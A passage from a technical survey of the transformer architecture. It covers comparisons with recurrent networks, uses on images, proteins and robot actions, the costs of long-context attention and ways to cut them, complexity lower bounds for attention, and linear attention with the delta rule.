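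The extrapolation is also very long, so the result is sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between them were a quarter larger or smaller, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to "heroically extrapolating" across about five orders of magnitude and to the lack of experiments on data and post-training. The LSTMs had one layer, which did better than two in these tests, and their training signal went back only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning might narrow the gap.

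In other ways, the study's design puts the transformer at a disadvantage. Its texts are only 128 tokens long, which leaves little room for an advantage at long distances, and it counts arithmetic operations instead of time, so it ignores the benefit of parallel training. The factor of 352 therefore mostly leaves out both of the structural advantages that the 2017 paper claimed. It measures how much an old-fashioned LSTM learns per operation, which seems to fall as compute budgets grow.

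### Compute, data and training methods as rival explanations

Growth in compute is the strongest alternative to the transformer as the major step in AI since 2016. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, it would have grown about 4,750-fold from 2017 to 2023, over ten times the gain they assign to the transformer. The two are hard to separate, though, because the transformer's steeper scaling curve made the extra compute worth buying, and its parallel training made it possible to use.

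Better data is another possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked a representative open model recipe and a public text collection for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses measured on different data aren't comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data was worth a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7.

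The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it doesn't measure the effect of switching from LSTMs. Its results do agree with Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that refinements to the transformer have brought modest gains in efficiency. Patel and Han add that efficiency is probably the wrong measure of those refinements, because many of them were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb worse text.

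The effect of pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of general text, is harder to quantify. The 2017 transformer wasn't pretrained and learned only from pairs of translated sentences. Pretraining doesn't require a transformer either, since ELMo, an influential 2018 system, was a pretrained LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues both trained their LSTMs and transformers to predict the next token on the same web text, so pretraining can't explain the differences they found. But neither study measured how much pretraining contributed. Pretraining may well explain why one model can do so many tasks, while the architecture helps explain why making that model so large was worthwhile.

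Reinforcement learning for reasoning came last. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to up to ten times more pretraining compute, though it made answers more expensive. They leave it out of their own accounting, which stops in 2023. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI notes that no published estimate fully captures progress in post-training. The factor of 10 is measured by capability and the factor of 352 by loss, so they aren't really comparable. The reasoning models were also built on top of existing language models.

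The transformer was probably the largest architectural change in this period. It's much less clear that it was the largest cause of progress, and for the past two years it almost certainly wasn't, because the architecture was already in place.

### The hardware lottery

The transformer may have overtaken recurrent networks because it suited the available chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where a research idea succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the algorithms had existed for decades, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. GPUs, developed for graphics and games, were good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later another team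 did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hardware can also hold a design back. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, use some unusual operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Chipmakers have little reason to fix this. When Hooker was writing, a new generation of chips took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so chipmakers design for operations that already have customers. This makes established methods even faster and new ones harder to try.

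Hooker's argument fits the transformer well, though Hooker doesn't discuss that architecture. Nearly all of a transformer's work in training is matrix multiplication, including the dot products that score queries against keys. The LSTM is a bad match for a GPU because it has to make its 1,000 updates one after another.

If the LSTM's main problem were that it couldn't train in parallel, an LSTM that could should do about as well as a transformer. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple tested this in *ParaRNN* (2025). They treat the 1,000 states of a 1,000-token text as the unknowns in 1,000 equations, one for each update. The program guesses all the states at once, replaces each update with a straight-line approximation, solves the simplified equations in parallel and repeats with the improved guesses. Each solution takes about ten rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm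 of the text's length. Three repetitions were enough, for a total of about 30 rounds instead of 1,000 steps. The method ran up to 665 times faster than simple step-by-step processing.

Danieli and colleagues used it to train language models of about 7 billion parameters. The LSTM reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a transformer. Mamba2, a newer recurrent design with a simpler update, did best with 8.62. Benchmark results for the LSTM and the transformer were mixed. With examples in the prompt, the LSTM scored 37.5% against the transformer's 34.3% on science questions, but 57.7% against 61.5% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

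This is good evidence that slow training held recurrent networks back, but it doesn't show that the LSTM of the 1990s could have matched the transformer. To make the equations quick to solve, Danieli and colleagues had to change the LSTM so that the entries of its state no longer influenced one another. They also put it in a transformer architecture, with the usual feed-forward networks and residual connections, and added two parts from Mamba. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with none of these changes, so some of the gap they extrapolated may come from the missing components around the recurrence rather than from the lack of attention.

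### Improved recurrent networks at equal compute

The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM that can also train in parallel. It alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward networks, much as a transformer alternates attention layers with them. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues used 672 training runs to compare it with transformers modeled on Meta's Llama 2. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At equal compute, the xLSTM had the lower loss across the whole range.

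The largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² operations, more than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves. At that budget, the extrapolated LSTM is hundreds of times less efficient than a transformer, but a modern recurrent network trained at such scales does better than a transformer. Recurrence alone therefore doesn't explain the old LSTM's shortcomings.

The xLSTM's advantage comes mainly from needing less computation. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each compute budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had roughly the same loss. But on long texts, here 8,192 tokens, the xLSTM's recurrent layers need less arithmetic than attention, so the xLSTM can be larger for the same compute budget. With texts of 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget was smaller still, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

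There are reasons to be careful with this result. The xLSTM's own developers ran the study, and they chose a 2023 transformer design without a mixture of experts or the newer, more efficient forms of attention. They also measured only average loss and did not test what the models could do.

Average loss over all positions can hide the weakness that Kaplan and colleagues found. *MesaNet* (2025) compares several modern recurrent models, including the xLSTM, with a transformer at each position in the text. Most of them predict better than the transformer near the beginning, but beyond a certain point the transformer predicts better than all of them. Modern recurrent networks have thus caught up on average loss per unit of compute, but they still make less use of a long context. This is a large part of why developers now combine recurrent layers with attention.

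## One architecture for text, images, proteins and robot actions

The comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks so far mostly used text, but an attention layer works on any list of vectors, not just those that represent language. To use it on another kind of data, a developer has to cut the data into tokens, turn each token into a vector, mark each token's position and choose what the network should predict.

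### Image patches

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied an almost unmodified transformer to images. Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. A patch consists of 768 numbers, three color values per pixel, which a learned matrix turns into the token's vector. Using patches rather than single pixels as tokens reduces the number of scores each attention head computes per layer from 2.5 billion to about 39,000. The model has no causal mask because the whole picture is available from the start. An extra token collects information from the patches, and the network uses that token's final vector to predict what the picture shows.

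The largest version learned from 303 million labeled images and then trained further on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million. It classified 88.55% of ImageNet's test images correctly. A large convolutional network trained on the same 303 million images reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computation. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers used between a quarter and half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same average accuracy.

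With less training data (ImageNet alone), convolutional networks did better than the transformer. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. The transformer has to learn these from examples, along with the layout of the picture. After training, the position vectors of patches in the same row or column had become similar.

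Many current vision-language models, which take in images and text together, still use a vision transformer to produce the image tokens.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a convolutional network to help predict that shape, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its replacement, AlphaFold 2, a new design that relies heavily on attention.

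Besides the protein's own sequence, the program takes in the aligned sequences of related proteins, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. The network keeps one table with a vector for every amino acid in every sequence, and another with a vector for every pair of amino acids in the protein. A stack of 48 blocks updates both tables. Some updates work on triangles of amino acids. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart, so the network uses the entries for AB and BC to revise the entry for AC. A final module predicts the positions of the atoms, using a form of attention that gives the same result however the molecule is rotated.

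In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Attention explains only part of this accuracy. The triangle updates come in two forms, one with attention and one without, and Jumper and colleagues got high accuracy from either form alone, though using both was better.

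*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) made the system more general, partly by removing specialized components. A token can now be an amino acid, a building block of DNA or RNA, or a single atom of a small molecule such as a drug. The processing of related sequences shrank to four blocks, and a diffusion module, which starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step, replaced the rotation-proof attention. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and most of the associated processing. It beat specialized tools in all but one of the categories tested.

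*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed those as well and used only general-purpose transformer blocks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its largest model averaged 0.837 on an easier benchmark, close to AlphaFold 2's 0.863. On proteins from CASP14, it scored 0.720 against AlphaFold 2's 0.845. Even these scores overstate what a plain transformer can do on its own, because most of the roughly 9 million training structures were predictions by earlier folding models, including AlphaFold.

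The best systems have since surpassed AlphaFold 3. Biohub (2026), a research organization, trained a protein language model called ESMC to predict amino acids in about 2.8 billion sequences. Its ESMFold2 turns ESMC's vectors into structures and beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, even without the related sequences. Adding those sequences improves its predictions further, so the language model hasn't made them redundant. Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its drug-design system more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein-drug pairs least like the training data.

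### Recorded decisions

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) treats decision-making as sequence prediction. The training data are recordings of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated body. Each time step becomes three tokens: the return-to-go (the total reward still to come), the situation, and the action taken. If an episode's rewards were 0, 1, 0 and 4, the returns-to-go would be 5, 5, 4 and 4. The model learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. To use the model, a developer enters a high return-to-go at the start, and the model generates the kind of action that preceded high rewards in the recordings.

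On nine datasets of recorded simulated movement, the Decision Transformer had an average score of 74.7, where 100 is expert level. Plain imitation of the recordings averaged 46.4, and CQL, a leading conventional method for learning from recordings, averaged 63.9. On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer scored roughly the same as CQL on three and far lower on the fourth, Qbert, with 15.4 against 104.2.

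Much of the Decision Transformer's success may come from imitating the best recordings. On three of the movement datasets, it scored 42.6, 67.6 and 74.0, while a model that copied only the best tenth of the data scored 42.9, 65.9 and 78.8. Combining the good parts of different recordings is harder. Suppose one recording goes efficiently from A to B and then wanders, and another wanders to B and then goes efficiently to C. Neither contains the best route from A to C. Chen and colleagues' model did find shortest paths on a small example graph after training on random walks, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this kind of stitching "the central limitation" of the approach.

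The Decision Transformer needs a separate network for each task. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single network, Gato, with 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks, including chatting, captioning images, playing Atari games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Text becomes tokens numbered from 0 to 31,999, and images become patches. Gato rescales continuous quantities, such as the torque at a robot's joint, to lie between −1 and 1 and sorts them into 1,024 bins. A rescaled value of 0.25 falls into bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. Gato predicts text and actions but not images.

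Gato scored more than half as well as an expert on over 450 of the tasks. The experts were mostly specialized agents whose recorded play Gato had learned to imitate, so it didn't discover these skills by itself. Sharing one network across tasks also seems to have made Gato worse at Atari games. It beat the average human on 23 of them, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

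### Robots today

Vision-language-action models are the current version of this idea. Developers take a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and train it further on robot recordings so that it maps camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" to movements. Some models output movements as discrete tokens, as Gato did. Others, such as π0 from 2024, start from random noise and refine it into a smooth movement. Some newer systems are built on a video model instead of a vision-language model.

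Large companies are investing in these models. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, announced on November 17, 2026, as a faster model for general-purpose robotics. *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model that was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot recordings.

It is hard to tell how good these models are, because tests on real robots are small and, as *X2Real* (2026) points out, difficult to reproduce at another institution. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes one of the more careful tests, in which five models each made 120 attempts to pick up a named object and put it in the right place, in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. With 120 attempts, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test could detect only fairly large differences between models.

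*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such models usually generalize better to visual changes than earlier ones, but that moving the camera or changing the starting positions disrupts them more than changing the lighting or the background. This may be because web images cover a wide range of lighting and backgrounds, while only robot data can teach a model how to adjust its movements when the camera moves.

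### Text diffusion and the order of generation

Like DiffusionGemma, most text diffusion models keep the transformer architecture and mainly change how the model is trained and the order in which it writes tokens. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes LLaDA, a 2025 model that uses Meta's Llama 3 architecture without the causal mask. In training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. To generate an answer, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in many of them at each step.

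An ordinary model needs 2,000 steps to write 2,000 tokens, while a diffusion model might need 64. Each diffusion step processes all the positions, so the total arithmetic can be greater, but a GPU can do much more of it in parallel.

The disadvantage is that tokens chosen in the same step can clash. Suppose the model has to pick a city from New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City, all equally likely. "New" has a 50% probability as the first word, and "City" has a 50% probability as the second. If the model picks the most likely word for each position at once, it writes "New City". If it samples the two words independently, half of its answers will name none of the four cities. Using more steps reduces the problem, but also the gain in speed. Raschka cites a benchmark, ParallelBench, on which parallel generation could severely lower quality.

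In 2025, Google announced an experimental system of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, which it described as significantly faster than its previous fastest model. It scored about the same on benchmarks as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model built for speed, so the gain in speed is real but only at the lower end of quality. Even if diffusion became the dominant method, transformers in the strict sense could remain in use, because models like LLaDA move information between tokens by softmax attention.

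### Where other designs compete

DNA is one of the clearest cases where a plain transformer is not the natural choice. A model that reads DNA one letter at a time has to process very long sequences, and attention over long sequences takes a lot of compute. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and can take in a million letters at once. It consists mostly of convolutional layers, with fewer attention layers. Before building its predecessor, Evo, the developers trained about 300 smaller models to compare architectures. The transformers predicted DNA worse than the alternatives at every level of compute, and designs based on long convolutions improved fastest as compute grew.

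Attention can also be unnecessary when the input is small and always has the same shape. Raschka reports on the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters whose accuracy on Sudoku rose from 74.7% to 87.4% when its developer replaced attention with a simpler layer that has fixed connections between positions. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so the model has less need to compute which positions matter to each other for each puzzle.

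### Generality or convenience

The transformer's success with so many kinds of data might suggest that it has captured something essential about intelligence. Reed and colleagues mention a similar argument from neuroscience. In 1978, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all regions of the brain's neocortex process information in much the same way, and others have concluded that a single algorithm might be enough for intelligence. Even if they are right, that algorithm may not resemble a transformer.

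Using one architecture for many tasks is also different from using one trained network for many tasks. A Vision Transformer and a protein model have similar layers but different parameters, so neither can use what the other learns. Their success mostly shows that the transformer layer makes few assumptions and learns well given enough data. A single network that gets better at one kind of task by learning another would be better evidence of general intelligence.

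Gato provides mixed evidence of this. Reed and colleagues trained smaller versions on different data and tested how well they learned new tasks. Training on text and images alone helped with collecting apples in a realistic-looking 3D world, didn't help with swinging up and balancing a pole, and made a simulated assembly task harder to learn. On an Atari boxing game, a network with no earlier training did best. Transfer between similar tasks looked much stronger. After training on data from a robot stacking only red blocks on blue ones, Gato learned to stack blue on green with 60% success, compared with 0.5% for a model that started from scratch, but Gato also had simulated examples of the new task, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

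These experiments are from 2022 and used small models. Today's vision-language-action models are stronger evidence of transfer, since what they learn from images and text seems to help robots handle new scenes. But they have trouble when the camera is moved, which suggests that the transfer is still partial.

The range of data that transformers can handle mainly shows that they are convenient. This convenience makes it more likely that the first AGI will contain a transformer, because developers can reuse the same chips, software and training methods for each new kind of data, and can feed several kinds into one network. But it is a weak argument for softmax attention in particular, since a recurrent network can read the same tokens. Reed and colleagues wrote that any general sequence model could have been used for Gato, and that they chose a transformer because it was simple and scaled well.

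## The cost of long contexts and how attention has been made cheaper

A coding agent that works on one task for hours keeps adding files, commands and test results to its context, which can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. At such lengths, attention needs a lot of computation and memory, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the context's length and the KV cache grows in proportion to the length.

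### Where the costs come from

In a text of n tokens, an attention head with a causal mask compares the first token's query with one key, the second token's query with two, and the last token's query with n. That adds up to n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. For 32,768 tokens, usually written 32K, the total is about 537 million. Doubling the text to 65,536 tokens raises the total to about 2.1 billion, four times as many. Generating the text one token at a time involves the same total, with each new token taking one more comparison per head than the one before.

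The rest of a layer's work grows only in proportion to n. In a layer with the proportions of the 2017 design and vectors of length d, the attention matrices and the feed-forward network take about 12d² multiplications per token. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values takes an average of about nd per token. The two are equal when n = 12d, which is about 49,000 tokens for d = 4,096. At a million tokens, the comparisons and averages take about 20 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the layer.

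A GPU doesn't have to store all these scores. A full table of 32,768 × 32,768 scores would take up 2 GiB per head at two bytes each, but a widely used method called FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks and discards them as it goes. The result is exact, and memory use grows only in proportion to the text's length. The arithmetic is still quadratic, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) points out.

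The KV cache is harder to avoid, because every later token may attend to any part of it. A layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each stores 4,096 numbers for keys and 4,096 for values per token. At two bytes per number, that is 16 KiB per token, or 512 MiB for 32,768 tokens. A model with 32 such layers would need 16 GiB for a single text, more than the 13 GiB needed for 7 billion parameters at the same precision. The GPU also has to read the cache again to generate each token.

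*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives how much memory different kinds of layer need at 32K tokens, based on the configuration of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Multiplying the length by 32 gives the figures for about a million tokens.

| Type of layer | What it stores | Memory at 32,768 tokens | Memory at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention | 32 keys and values per token | 512 MiB | 16 GiB |
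| Grouped-query attention | 8 keys and values per token | 128 MiB | 4 GiB |
| Grouped-query attention with a sliding window | 8 keys and values for each of the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB | 16 MiB |

### Ways to shrink the cache and skip comparisons

The total size of the cache is the size of each entry times the number of entries per layer times the number of layers that keep their own cache, so savings on different factors multiply. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, groups methods for shrinking the cache by these three factors.

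Grouped-query attention makes each token's entry in the key-value cache smaller. Several heads keep their own queries but share one key and one value, so 32 query heads with 8 shared keys and values need a quarter of the memory that 32 separate keys and values would. The number of comparisons doesn't change, because each of the 32 queries is still compared with every token's key. Sharing makes the heads less flexible, since those in a group can no longer match their queries against entirely different features of a token.

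Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each token's cache entry in another way. The layer multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get one short vector, called a latent, and stores only that. Other learned matrices expand the latent into keys and values for all the heads. The compression is low-rank, meaning the full set of keys and values can vary in only as many independent ways as the latent has numbers. A latent of 512 numbers would replace the 8,192 that the multi-head layer stores per token, shrinking the cache 16-fold.

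A sliding window limits the number of entries by letting each token attend only to, say, the last 4,096 tokens and deleting older entries. At 32K tokens, this also reduces the comparisons per head from 537 million to about 126 million. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because a token 4,000 positions back has attended to tokens 4,000 positions further back in the layer below. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier research which found that, in practice, this works over much shorter distances than the arithmetic suggests.

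For this reason, developers usually combine window layers with some layers that attend to the whole context. Olmo 3 uses windows in three quarters of its layers. With the table's grouped-query figures, four layers in that ratio use 176 MiB of memory at 32K tokens, while four full layers would use 512 MiB. At a million tokens the one full layer accounts for nearly all the memory, so this ratio can reduce memory use by close to a factor of four, but no more.

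Sparse attention keeps distant tokens available but lets each query attend to only a few of them. The patterns can be fixed in advance or depend on the content. DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) uses a small component called an indexer to select the highest-scoring earlier tokens, then runs ordinary softmax attention on those alone. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the number of comparisons remains quadratic in context length, but each comparison takes much less computation. Selection alone saves no cache memory, because a token that one query skips may matter to a later one. If the indexer misses a relevant token, the attention step can't recover it.

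### DeepSeek-V4 step by step

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Both accept a million tokens. DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate through most of the network.

The Compressed Sparse Attention layer merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. It then selects among these entries. For each token, the layer computes two provisional entries, one for the token's own block of four and one for the next block. Each compressed entry is a softmax-weighted average of eight provisional entries, four from the current block and four from the previous one. Because of this overlap, a phrase that straddles two blocks isn't simply cut in half.

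An indexer then gives each compressed entry s a score for the current token:

score(s) = Σₕ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ)

Here kₛ is a small key for the entry, the qₕ are several small queries, and the wₕ are weights. The queries and weights are both computed from the current token. With two queries, weights of 0.5 and 1, and dot products of 6 and −2, the score would be 0.5 × 6 + 1 × 0 = 3. The indexer computes these scores in 4-bit arithmetic, which takes little compute. The layer keeps the entries with the highest scores and runs softmax attention on them. All heads share each entry, which serves as both key and value.

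The Heavily Compressed Attention layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. A million tokens shrink to about 7,800 entries, few enough that each query can attend to all of them without an indexer. This layer covers the whole text, but in less detail than the other kind of layer, which attends only to selected parts.

Both kinds also keep a short sliding window of uncompressed entries. A token can't attend to a compressed entry that contains later tokens, so without the window it couldn't attend to the earlier tokens in its own block.

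At a million tokens, Pro needs 27% as much computation per generated token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10% as much KV cache. Flash needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache. A conventional model with 8 shared keys and values per layer, like the one in the table, would need about 50 times as much cache as either. These are DeepSeek's own estimates, and part of the gain comes from storing and multiplying numbers at lower precision. For example, storing most of each entry at 8 bits instead of 16 nearly halves the cache.

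DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, drops the 128-fold compression and instead saves memory by sharing cache entries between layers. Some layers compute their own entries and select which ones to attend to. Others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make a new selection, and the rest reuse both. The cache also uses 4-bit numbers. The part that covers the whole text takes 890 bytes per token across all layers, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. That is about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used. Extending the context 256-fold, from 4K to a million tokens, raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter. Most of the later indexers search a limited pool of candidates, but at least one layer still scans the whole text for every token, so the total computation still grows with the square of the length when the text is long enough.

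It is less clear how much the compression reduces quality. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only small losses from several of its shortcuts, and the new base model roughly matches V4-Pro's base model on knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. But the new model was also trained on better data, so this comparison can't separate out the effect of the attention design.

DeepSeek-V4 is still a transformer in the strict sense, because it uses softmax-weighted averages to move information both when a layer merges tokens and when a query reads the merged entries.

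### Whether attention has to take quadratic time

These designs need less computation because they compute something other than the original attention formula. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), Keles and colleagues proved a version of the common claim that the original formula can't be computed much faster than in quadratic time. However, their proof assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which was refuted in October 2026.

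SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. SETH is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

*Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) proves similar bounds for approximate attention by linking it to a problem called Orthogonal Vectors. Given two lists of N vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to decide whether any vector from one list has a dot product of zero with any vector from the other. Checking every pair takes about N² steps.

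The reduction from k-SAT to this problem splits the n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings, and each setting becomes a vector with a 1 for every condition it fails to satisfy. A setting of one half and a setting of the other together satisfy every condition exactly when no condition has a 1 in both vectors. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that found such a pair in N^(2−δ) steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^((1−δ/2)n) steps, which SETH rules out.

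Attention also compares every vector in one list with every vector in another. If the keys are one list and the queries are the other with its signs reversed, an orthogonal pair scores 0 and every other pair has a negative score. Scaling up the scores makes softmax give far more weight to the zeros, so a fast and accurate attention algorithm could be used to determine whether an orthogonal pair exists.

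OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted SETH with an algorithm that solves k-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The argument from SETH to the conclusion about attention is still valid, but it no longer supports that conclusion because SETH is false. The conclusion may still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

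The later assumption in the argument, the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs essentially N² steps, may still hold. It was still open in November 2026, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), and nobody knows how to use the new k-SAT algorithms to solve Orthogonal Vectors faster. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that two earlier sets of lower bounds for attention follow directly from this conjecture, so the refutation doesn't affect them. If the proofs of Keles and colleagues can also start from this conjecture, the refutation doesn't affect their bounds either.

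However, there is less reason to trust the conjecture than there was a year ago. SETH no longer supports it, and several similar conjectures were refuted within weeks of each other. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted one that had supported the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors for longer vectors. In the conjecture's favor, Chukhin proved that simple circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than checking every pair, but such circuits are far weaker than real computers.

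None of this makes attention faster. The argument shows that fast attention would lead to fast k-SAT, but it doesn't show the converse. Even for k-SAT the gain is theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, on any input that could fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination. The gain from another of the autumn's refutations is also small. It reduced the time for a problem called 3SUM from about n² to n^1.9992, which for a million numbers saves about 1% before any overhead.

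The lower bounds were also narrower than the popular claim even while SETH stood. They apply to computing attention accurately on worst-case inputs, and a trained model's queries and keys are not chosen to be as difficult as possible. Keles and colleagues themselves showed that linear time is possible if a polynomial replaces the exponential in softmax. The bounds also don't rule out training a model to work well with an operation that requires less computation, as DeepSeek did.

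### The context a model can use

A model that accepts a million tokens may still fail to find relevant information in them. In one test, MRCR, the model must retrieve a particular passage from among several similar ones hidden in a long conversation. With eight similar passages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting scored above 0.82 out of 1 at lengths up to 256K tokens, but 0.59 at a million, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

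The decline can start at much shorter contexts in small models. On RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo 3 7B scored 95.8 at 4K tokens, 83.2 at 16K and 70.9 at 64K.

Longer contexts may weaken recall partly because the extra tokens draw attention away from the relevant one, and Tan and colleagues mention such interference as a cause. Suppose the token that a query needs scores 10 and every other token scores 0. The right token's weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), where n is the number of other tokens. This weight is 85% when n is 4,000, 41% when n is 32,000 and only 2% when n is a million. To keep it at 85% with a million other tokens, the score would have to rise to about 15.5.

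Sparse attention could help here. If an indexer narrows a million tokens to 512 and keeps the right one, that token's weight in this example rises to 98%. Compression can hurt, because merging neighboring tokens loses some fine detail, as Sebastian Raschka notes. A name or line number that shares its entry with 127 other tokens may be hard to recover exactly. We can't tell from the MRCR scores how much either effect contributes to V4-Pro's decline.

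Training also affects how well a model handles long contexts. Merrill and colleagues extended the context of one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, keeping the layers otherwise the same. The model scored 76.9 at 64K when they adjusted its rotary position encoding, and 85.0 when they removed the encoding late in training. The version without the encoding was slightly worse at 4K.

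## Recurrent layers and the models that mix them with attention

DeepSeek-V4 and the other compressed designs slow the growth of the KV cache, but it still grows with every token. A recurrent layer avoids this by keeping a state of fixed size, however long the text gets. Most recurrent layers in today's large language models belong to the linear attention family, and the simplest linear attention layer follows from the attention formula in a few steps.

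### From attention to a recurrence

Softmax attention weights each earlier value vᵢ by exp(kᵢᵀq), scaled so that the weights add up to one. Suppose a layer drops the exponential and the scaling and uses the dot product kᵢᵀq itself as the weight. Its output is then

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢᵀq) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

The two sides are equal because the grouping of a matrix product doesn't affect the result. The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the layer can build it up token by token in a table S and discard the keys and values:

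S ← S + vkᵀ,  output = Sq

Here vkᵀ is a table with a row for each number in v and a column for each number in k, and each entry is the product of the two. This shortcut doesn't work for softmax attention, because no fixed-size table can reproduce the exponential exactly for every query.

A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token, whether it is the tenth or the millionth. In Olmo Hybrid, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, each recurrent layer has 30 heads, each with a 192 × 96 table of numbers. Merrill and colleagues report that these tables take 1.05 MiB of memory per layer, compared with 128 MiB for a grouped-query attention layer at 32K tokens.

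### The delta rule

Plain linear attention can only add to its table, so it returns the wrong result when a value changes. Suppose a program sets a variable to 3 and later to 5, and the layer writes both numbers under the same key k, a unit vector. The table becomes 3kᵀ + 5kᵀ, and a query equal to k reads back 8 instead of 5.

The delta rule first reads what the table already holds under the key, which is Sk, and writes only the difference:

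S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The layer computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If β is 1 at both writes, the first stores 3. At the second, Sk is 3, so the layer adds 5 − 3 = 2, and a later query returns 5. If β were 0.5 at the second write, the query would return 4. Values stored under keys at right angles to k don't change.

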